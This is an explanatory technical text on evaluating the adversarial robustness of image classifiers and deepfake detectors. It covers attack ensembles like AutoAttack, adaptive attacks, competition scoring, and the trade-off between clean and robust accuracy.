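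The deepfake study by Hussain and colleagues fails this check in one place. After compression, their basic white-box attack fooled XceptionNet on 58.46% of frames, while their basic black-box attack fooled it on 63.69%. Gradient masking can't be the main reason, because the white-box attack had worked on nearly every frame before compression. It had stopped at the decision boundary, after making much smaller changes than the black-box attack. The failed check still correctly indicates that 58.46% is not the worst case.

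These checks matter most when an attack seems to fail, because a weak attack can easily produce a success rate of 20% but not a genuine one of 99%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list to certify a defence, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every test, and some of the strongest defences of the time didn't satisfy every item.

### A curve that rises

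Mahmood and colleagues trained networks to recognise marked ballot bubbles and measured accuracies that failed the first two checks. They attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the network under test had classified correctly. They used APGD, an iterative gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, with two different losses. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attack for two networks whose training data included ambiguous marks.

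| Epsilon | VGG-16, cross-entropy | VGG-16, logit gap | ResNet-20, cross-entropy | ResNet-20, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 49.2% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

With the cross-entropy loss, VGG-16's accuracy falls to 0 at 64/255 and then rises to 45.3% at 255/255. The 45.3% can't be its robust accuracy, since every perturbation that worked at 64/255 is still allowed at 255/255. An evaluator who stopped at 64/255 would have seen nothing wrong. For ResNet-20, the error shows as soon as epsilon goes from 4/255 to 8/255.

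The cause is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. ResNet-20 gave one marked image logits of about 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the calculation rounded to zero. The rounded predictions match the correct answers exactly, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Using the difference between the two logits as the loss avoids this problem, and both networks then fall to 0.

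Large logits had misled evaluators of defensive distillation in the same way, but these networks had no defence, so an ordinary classifier that is confident can also look robust by accident.

Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, shows why an evaluator needs more than one check. When the attack used cross-entropy as its loss, the network's measured accuracy stayed at 100% up to an epsilon of 255/255. The success rate was always zero, so it never fell as epsilon grew, and the network passed the first check but failed the second. When the attack used the logit gap instead, accuracy fell to 50% at 64/255 and to 0% at 255/255.

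An evaluator can prevent measured accuracy from rising with epsilon by carrying successes forward, since an adversarial example found at 4/255 remains valid at every larger budget. This improves the estimate, but the evaluator should check the separate runs first, because carrying successes forward hides any rise in accuracy that would warn of a weak attack. It would have brought VGG-16's accuracy at 255/255 down to the correct value of 0, but it could have left the figure for the ResNet-20 in the table as high as 16.8%.

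### Taking the worst result for each image

Cross-entropy was slightly more effective than the logit gap against VGG-16 at 16/255 and 32/255, but it failed badly at 255/255. No loss or attack is strongest in every case, so Carlini and colleagues recommend running several and keeping the result that is worst for the classifier on each image.

Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 6 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 9. Each leaves an accuracy of 40%. Together they fool nine images, so the estimate of robust accuracy should be 10%. Reporting the result of either attack alone would overstate it by 30 percentage points. For minimum-norm attacks, the evaluator builds the curve from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image.

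AutoAttack is the best-known package of this kind. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that users don't have to tune them:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR)
- FAB, which searches for a nearby decision boundary
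- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients

The DLR loss avoids the problem of scale. It divides the correct class's lead over its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign. If the correct class has a logit of 2.0 and the others have 0.5 and −1.0, the loss is −(1.5 / 3.0), or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the loss unchanged.

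This loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work on a detector whose only classes are Real and Fake. Mahmood and colleagues had the same problem when classifying bubbles as marked or blank, and they dropped the division, which left the logit gap. Anyone who applies AutoAttack to a deepfake detector has to make a similar change and should report it.

The choice of attack can change how defences rank, just as the choice of epsilon can. Croce and Hein tested ten CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 with two versions of APGD, both using the DLR loss. The first pushed each image away from its correct label. The second pushed it towards particular wrong labels, which lowered the measured accuracy by 1.1 to 5.8 points. A defence by Alayrac and colleagues had higher accuracy than one by Carmon and colleagues under the first version (62.03% against 60.64%) but lower accuracy under the second (56.27%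 against 59.54%).

AutoAttack itself can miss errors. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding the attack that brought the largest improvement per query. Under L-infinity, the larger combination and AutoAttack agreed to within 1 point on all 30 models at the standard budgets. Under L2, the ImageNet model I3 had an accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack but 15.5% against the combination.

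Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving time by first testing a new model with 4,000 queries per image. If its curve already lies below that of an established model tested with 12,000, they reject the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve further. This proves that the new model would lose the full test, but not that it is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it more.

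### Attacks designed for the defence

A standard attack package can fail against a defence that its designers never considered. An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. The attack has to account for any cleaning the defence applies to images before classifying them, and it has to work on average over any random choices the defence makes. Its loss also has to measure what the attacker wants, because otherwise even a perfect search can reach the best possible loss without causing an error.

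In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still overcame all 13 defences, reducing accuracy substantially below what each paper had claimed. The new attacks were simpler than the original ones and used only known techniques. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

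Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. Passing AutoAttack is therefore a minimum standard. Failing it shows that a defence isn't robust, but if the defence passes, the evaluator still has to work out why the attacks failed and try to remove the cause.

### The same attack in different software

Even a well-designed attack can perform badly because of its code. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, allowing each at most 2,000 queries per image. (They report 815 experiments in total, although the breakdown they give adds up to 650.)

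Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result that all the attacks achieved together. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found and build a robustness curve from these minimums. The score is

optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the epsilon at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε₀. An attack that matches the best curve scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples scores 0%.

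Suppose the distances given earlier for model A are the best that anyone has found. Clean accuracy ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 levels, so ρ × ε₀ is 9.0. The area under the best curve up to ε₀ is 5.9. If another attack needs one more level on each of the nine images, the area under its curve is 6.7, and its score is (9.0 − 6.7) / (9.0 − 5.9), or 74%.

The score is relative to the attacks tested, so an attack can score 100% and still be far from the true minimum if all of them miss the same adversarial examples. No attack in AttackBench averaged 100% across the models of either dataset, which is another reason to combine several attacks.

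The largest differences came from software libraries. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues trace this to ART using five random starting points where the original used one. The extra starts used up the permitted queries before the attack could try smaller budgets, so the gap is partly a result of the query limit and might shrink without it. The gap was smaller under L-infinity, at 97.5% against 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues repeated the 90.9% and 26% in a 2025 summary of the work without naming the norm, so a reader could easily apply them to L-infinity tests.

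An attack's original code can perform worse than another library's version. On ImageNet under L-infinity, APGD scored 39.1% in its original version and 97.0% in the AdvLib library. The two versions used different losses by default. An evaluator should therefore report the library, its version and all the settings along with the name of the attack. A quick test on a model known to be weak can also show whether the code works at all.

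### One score for success and image quality

Competitions need a single number to rank their entries, and some organisers combine the success of an attack with the quality of the altered images. IPLAB's *AADD-2025* (2025) announced a contest to alter AI-generated images so that deepfake detectors would classify them as real while the images still looked like the originals. Teams received 1,403 fake images and two of the four detectors. The other two remained hidden until the final round.

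The scoring rule, which the winning team prints in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), rewards each success with the structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered image and the original:

score = sum of SSIM over every image and detector where the label is Real

With four detectors, the highest possible score is 4 × 1,403, or 5,612. An image that fools three detectors and has an SSIM of 0.9 earns 2.7 points.

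According to IPLAB's programme, *MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by the team that came second, and *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came third. The success counts below for Seo and colleagues follow from their published percentages, and they calculated their own score.

| | Seo and colleagues | Göller and colleagues |
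|---|---|---|
| Successes on the two known detectors | 2,805 | 2,758 |
| Successes on the two hidden detectors | 201 | 99 |
| Mean SSIM | 0.914 | 0.934 |
| Score | 2,747 | 2,679 |
| Score if SSIM counts from 0.8 | 1,711 | 1,967 |

Seo and colleagues had more successes, but Göller and colleagues had better images, so their ranking depends on how the scoring weighs successes against image quality. Under the official rule, Seo and colleagues would have lost about 30 points if the SSIM of every successful image had been 0.01 lower, and 33 more successes would have made up the loss. The rule therefore favours attackers who accept more noise.

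The last row uses a stricter rule. A success earns nothing at an SSIM of 0.8, one point at 1, and a proportional amount in between, while an image below 0.8 loses points. Göller and colleagues then win clearly, and the order changes with any starting point above about 0.46. A stricter rule is easy to defend, since Eddoubi and colleagues measured a mean SSIM of 0.63 for attacks at 16/255, and no attacker would want to use images from much of the scale below that. But the data don't determine where the scale should start.

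All four detectors count equally, and each team earned more than 90% of its successes on the two it could study in advance. The score is therefore a poor measure of transfer, which the hidden detectors were meant to test. Seo and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM, an older attack, with an additional model to learn from. It had 213 successes on the hidden detectors and a slightly higher SSIM than their own method, and would have won if only those detectors had counted, but its overall score was only 2,480. Some of the successes on the hidden detectors may also be images that those detectors would have missed anyway, because the check that every original was recognised as fake covered only the known detectors.

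A 2026 contest, the ImageCLEF deepfake task, used different weights. Its *quality* score is the average of two similarity scores, one for facial landmarks and one for identity. The final score is quality multiplied by a weighted average of the evasion rates, with a weight of 0.7 for detectors built by other participants and 0.3 for the organisers' own. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports one team's results: 0.62 for quality, 0.58 for evading participants' detectors and 0.90 for evading the organisers'. The final score was 0.42. Swapping the two weights would raise it to 0.50 with the same images. With the original weights, using only the landmark score for quality would give 0.53, and using only the identity score would give 0.31.

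Adding conditions to a contest makes these choices harder. IPLAB's *ACM AADD Challenge 2026* (2026) includes compression and processing like that on social media. This brings the test closer to real use, but the organizers must also decide how much each condition should count.

Outside a competition, an evaluator rarely needs a combined score. It is clearer to set a maximum distortion or minimum SSIM in advance and report the success rate over all images, counting those that miss the threshold as failures. If a combined score is unavoidable, publishing its components lets readers apply their own weights and see whether the top-ranked attack changes.

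## The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

A classifier that withstands attacks well often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Comparing models by robust accuracy alone may therefore lead to choosing one that does worse on nearly all the inputs it receives in use. The loss in clean accuracy depends on the data and on how the developers made the model robust, and researchers disagree about whether better training could remove it.

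### Adversarial training

Most robust image classifiers come from adversarial training. In ordinary training, a program shows the network labelled images and adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. In adversarial training, the program first attacks each image, using the network as it stands at that moment. It then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the attacked image its original label. Training therefore looks for the parameters θ that achieve

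minimum over θ of the average of ( maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) )

Here L is the loss, x the image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. The attack searches for the δ that maximizes the loss, and the training step adjusts the network to reduce that loss. Each adjustment gives the network new weaknesses, so the program has to attack again at every step. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a typical ten-step attack makes a training step take nine times as much computation.

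Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, because the attacked images act as extra examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw this most clearly on MNIST. On full datasets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and larger training epsilons lowered it further.

The usual explanation is that the network can rely only on patterns that survive the attack. Suppose two animals have faint textures that differ by 6 levels at each pixel. With a budget of 2/255, an attacker can't move one texture halfway to the other, so the network can still use the difference. With 4/255, the attacker can move it past the halfway point, and the texture becomes misleading. A network trained at 4/255 learns to ignore the texture, so it misclassifies ordinary photographs in which the texture was the best clue.

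### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right but which lie within epsilon of the decision boundary, so an attack can push them across. Robust error is the sum of the two. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the natural error is 20%, the boundary error 60% and the robust error 80%. This sum is the identity between clean accuracy and conditional success rate, written in terms of errors.

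Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, with labels that alternate between positive and negative in bands of width epsilon. A classifier that labels every band correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within epsilon of the next band. If a classifier instead labels every input positive, it is wrong on half of them, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is also 50%. The example is extreme because a perturbation of size epsilon can reach inputs whose true label is different.

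Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy. It adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for the largest change a perturbation can make to the network's output. A weight, 1/λ, sets how much the penalty counts. The table shows the errors of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
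|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and increased robust accuracy by 0.4, which is within the variation between runs. The robust errors come from a 20-step attack, so the true errors are probably higher.

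On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1 rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss is smaller because the task is easier.

### A case where no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data the trade-off is unavoidable, however good the training. In their example, every input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has two kinds of features:

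- One strong feature, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time.
- Many weak features, each of which is random noise with a slight lean towards the class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations from zero, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. To achieve high clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features.

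An attacker with an epsilon of 0.06 can move every weak feature from an average of 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong class, and a classifier that relies on them alone is right 0.13% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 to −1.

The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. On 1,000 inputs, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 10 errors, and the strong feature is wrong for 50 of the inputs. Even if all 10 errors fall among those 50, the classifier gets the other 40 right, so it agrees with the weak features in 80% of the cases where the two kinds disagree.

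The attacker now reverses the weak features of the 950 inputs. Each one then looks exactly like an ordinary member of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features 80% of the time. It gets 760 wrong and 190 right. For the remaining 50 inputs, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class, and the classifier gets them all wrong. Its robust accuracy is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Spreading the 10 errors differently would only lower this figure.

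In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy by using only the strong feature. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

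There is good evidence that networks use such weak features in real images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained a network on medical images and then altered each training image, by at most 4/255, until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled the image with that class, so a specialist would have seen ordinary images with random labels. They then trained a second network on these images alone. On unaltered images of tissue, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. The second network could only have learned this from patterns too faint for the specialist to see, so these patterns must carry real information about the class.

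### Whether real images force the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary image datasets. The theorem requires classes that overlap when an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, which can't happen if images with different labels always differ by more than 2ε at some pixel.

They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

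| Dataset | Epsilon | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All four distances are well above 2ε. Some of the budgets are smaller than usual, but the distances still exceed 2ε at the standard budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any data separated in this way. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an input that moves by less than r is still closest to its own class. They conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off.

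Their experiments support this. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. So the network could be both accurate and robust on the images it had learned from, but did not carry this over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped most with TRADES. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, it raised only clean accuracy.

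The weak point of the argument is the inference that training can find the ideal classifier because it exists. The ideal classifier needs to know every possible image of each class, whereas a real one learns from a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which one fragile feature reveals the label, while the robust features determine it through a rule that the learner doesn't know. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every problem in the family, and a simple method learns to classify clean inputs perfectly. But the paper proves that every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, when guessing between two classes would give 50%.

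If training causes the loss of clean accuracy, developers can hope to reduce it with more data and better methods, and the trade-off measured on today's models doesn't show how small the loss could become. In that case, developers also can't excuse a defence's poor clean accuracy as mathematically necessary. Someone choosing among existing models, though, faces the same loss whichever side is right.

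### What recent models lose

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, trained the same architectures at several values of epsilon. Their epsilon limits the L2 norm of the distortion, so it can't be compared with L-infinity limits such as 8/255. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 distortion of 3 changes each colour value by about 2 levels on the 0-255 scale if the attacker spreads it evenly. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet100.

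| Training epsilon (L2) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Epsilon of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.00% | 45.92% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 79.28% | 73.60% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 77.16% | 68.44% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 74.30% | 60.86% | 1 |
| 3 | 69.88% | 47.54% | 3 |

Clean accuracy falls by 9.1 points from the first row to the last, although training at an epsilon of 0.25 did not reduce it. Across four architectures, the drop at an epsilon of 3 ranged from 7.0 points for a DenseNet-161 to 16.1 for a VGG-16.

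Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack falls as the training epsilon rises, and the last model is barely better than the undefended one. This doesn't show that training at larger values of epsilon makes a model less robust, because the attack also gets stronger further down the table. Klabunde and colleagues state the test budget only for the undefended model, which implies that they tested each of the others at its own training epsilon. Only the first two rows share a budget, and there adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by almost 28 points.

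The model trained at an epsilon of 3 has a clean accuracy of 69.88%. No model can be more accurate under attack than without one, so this model can't exceed 69.88% at a test epsilon of 0.25. The model trained at 0.25 scored 73.60% there. Unless a stronger attack would lower that figure considerably, the model trained at 0.25 is the better choice for an evaluator who cares only about small perturbations.

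Mouton and colleagues trained networks on five sets of medical images, with and without adversarial training at an L-infinity distortion of 4/255. They tested the networks with AutoAttack under the same norm. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. On the tissue images, clean accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, while accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to 57.45%. Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further.

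Mouton and colleagues' results also show that robust training can be more useful than clean accuracy suggests. When they blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, without any attack, the robust network averaged 45.78% on tissue images and the ordinary one 24.89%. On retinal scans, the averages were 60.90% and 27.72%. Chest X-rays for pneumonia were the exception. A hospital whose images vary in quality might therefore prefer the robust network even if it expects no attackers. However, they didn't train the ordinary networks on degraded images, which might have closed part of the gap with less loss of clean accuracy.

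### A method reported to improve both

Redgrave and Czajka's method leaves the most informative parts of each training image unaltered and is meant to raise both clean and robust accuracy. Their results on CIFAR-10 support this for one of two networks.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 74.39% | 28.40% |
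| ResNet-18, their method | 82.34% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet, standard adversarial training | 83.85% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet, their method | 86.07% | 36.50% |

On the ResNet-18, clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 7 or 8 points. On the WideResNet, clean accuracy rose by 2 points but robust accuracy fell by 9, which is the familiar trade-off. The WideResNet with standard training also scored higher on both measures than the ResNet-18 with the new method, so using a larger network improved accuracy more than changing the method did.

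The standard ResNet-18 was also a weak baseline. With TRADES, Redgrave and Czajka obtained 75.52% clean accuracy and 25.14% robust accuracy from this architecture, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 83.82% and 49.67% at one of their settings in 2019. Their attack was weaker than AutoAttack, which probably explains only a small part of the 25-point gap in robust accuracy. Better tuning alone can raise both accuracies, so when a paper reports gains in both, it is worth checking whether its baseline matches the best published results for the same architecture.

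### How far the best models have come

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255, when the best model on RobustBench had 71%. The best clean accuracy on the dataset was close to 100% at the time. For ImageNet at 4/255, the best model in Scionis and colleagues' comparison had a robust accuracy of 54.1%. Leaderboards change, so it is best to check RobustBench for the current record and quote the model's clean accuracy with it.

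Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for robust accuracy. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Their record model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Matching their estimate of human robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many. These predictions assume current methods, so a more efficient method could change them.

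They estimate that people would score only about 90% on the attacked images. In a small study, they showed people images from attacks that had fooled their best model, and concluded that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. If so, a model that scores 74% is 16 points short of a realistic maximum, rather than 26 points short of 100%. This mismatch between image and label may be more common with robust models than with ordinary ones, because earlier work found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people too.

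This finding also weakens the argument from separated classes. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54 levels apart, but a change of 8 levels made people reject the label of some images. Distances between images in a dataset therefore overstate how far apart the classes are, and some of the missing robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably unattainable.

Most of the remaining gap is still due to the networks themselves. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the newest from 2024, and judged networks "nowhere near as robust as human vision". They generated images that each network confidently assigned to a class and measured how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions,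 compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Such a network confidently classifies as cats a vast range of images that look like noise to a person. For the most robust networks, the number was about 250, still 25 times the figure for photographs.

### An adversarially trained deepfake detector

In *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained deepfake detectors to withstand attacks. They added terms to the usual loss that favor similar representations of a video before and after an attack, and different representations of real and fake videos. They trained on three of the four manipulation methods in FaceForensics++ and tested on the one left out, leaving out each in turn. The table gives the average AUC for whole videos, in percent, under a ten-step attack at 8/255.

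| Version of the RealForensics detector | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.5 | 1.1 |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.4 | 73.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 76.7 |
| Khan and colleagues' method | 89.8 | 80.7 |

Standard adversarial training lowered AUC on unattacked videos by 13.1 points, while the new method lowered it by only 1.7 and performed better under attack. Much of the loss from the standard method was therefore avoidable on this task.

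The AUC of 80.7 probably overestimates the worst-case AUC. Another of their attacks reduced it to 73.9, and ten steps are few, since some of the networks Huang and colleagues tested lost a lot of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps.

Khan and colleagues also retrained XceptionNet and MesoNet, the two detectors from the running example. Retraining raised XceptionNet's accuracy from 1.9% to 80.6% and MesoNet's from 0% to 74.1% against the white-box attack that Hussain and colleagues built to survive compression. The results table doesn't include clean accuracy for these two detectors, so readers can't tell how much retraining lowered it, if at all.

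### Choosing by how often attacks happen

Suppose an operator has to choose between two models. Model A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Model B has 85% and 60%. If a share q of all inputs carries a successful worst-case attack or an attempt at one, the overall accuracies are

A: 95% × (1 − q)

B: 85% × (1 − q) + 60% × q

| Share of inputs attacked | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
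| 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 83.8% |
| 14.3% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 77.5% |

Model B wins once attackers alter more than about 14% of inputs. For any two models, the break-even share is

q = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained)

which is 10 / (10 + 60) here. For Mouton and colleagues' tissue images, it is 12.5 / (12.5 + 57.4), or about 18%. For the TRADES networks with weights of 1 and 5, it is 5.3 / (5.3 + 6.0), or 47%. The higher weight therefore pays off only if almost half of all inputs are attacks.

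The break-even share depends on how strong the attacks are. If a stronger attack lowered model B's robust accuracy to 40%, the share would rise to 20%. Real attackers may also be weaker than the evaluator. If they can only query the models, and their attacks leave A with 50% accuracy and B with 75%, the share rises to 29%.

Few systems face attacks on 14% of their inputs. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary street signs, so its designer may be tempted to ignore robustness. But the break-even share is 14% only if all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does c times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the break-even share becomes 10 / (10 + 60c). With c = 10, it falls to 1.6%.

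For a deepfake detector, the choice between models A and B depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 1% of uploads are fake and that attackers alter only fakes. Attacks then make up at most 1% of inputs, and model A is the better choice whenever all errors do equal harm. If every fake carried an attack, model B would be the better choice only if a missed fake did more than 16.5 times as much harm as a false alarm on a real video. The platform has to judge whether it does, and the answer may differ between a film parody and a forged statement by a candidate on the eve of an election.

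The share of attacked inputs can also depend on which model the operator uses. Attackers who learn that every attempt succeeds against model A have a reason to make more attempts. Suppose they would alter 20% of inputs if the operator used A but only 5% if it used B. Accuracy would then be 76.0% with A and 83.8% with B, even though A would be more accurate if the share were 5% for both. The operator should therefore estimate a separate share for each model.

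Attackers who face model B can also keep uploading new videos. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three videos gets through is 78%. Limiting repeated uploads would give the platform protection that neither accuracy figure reflects.
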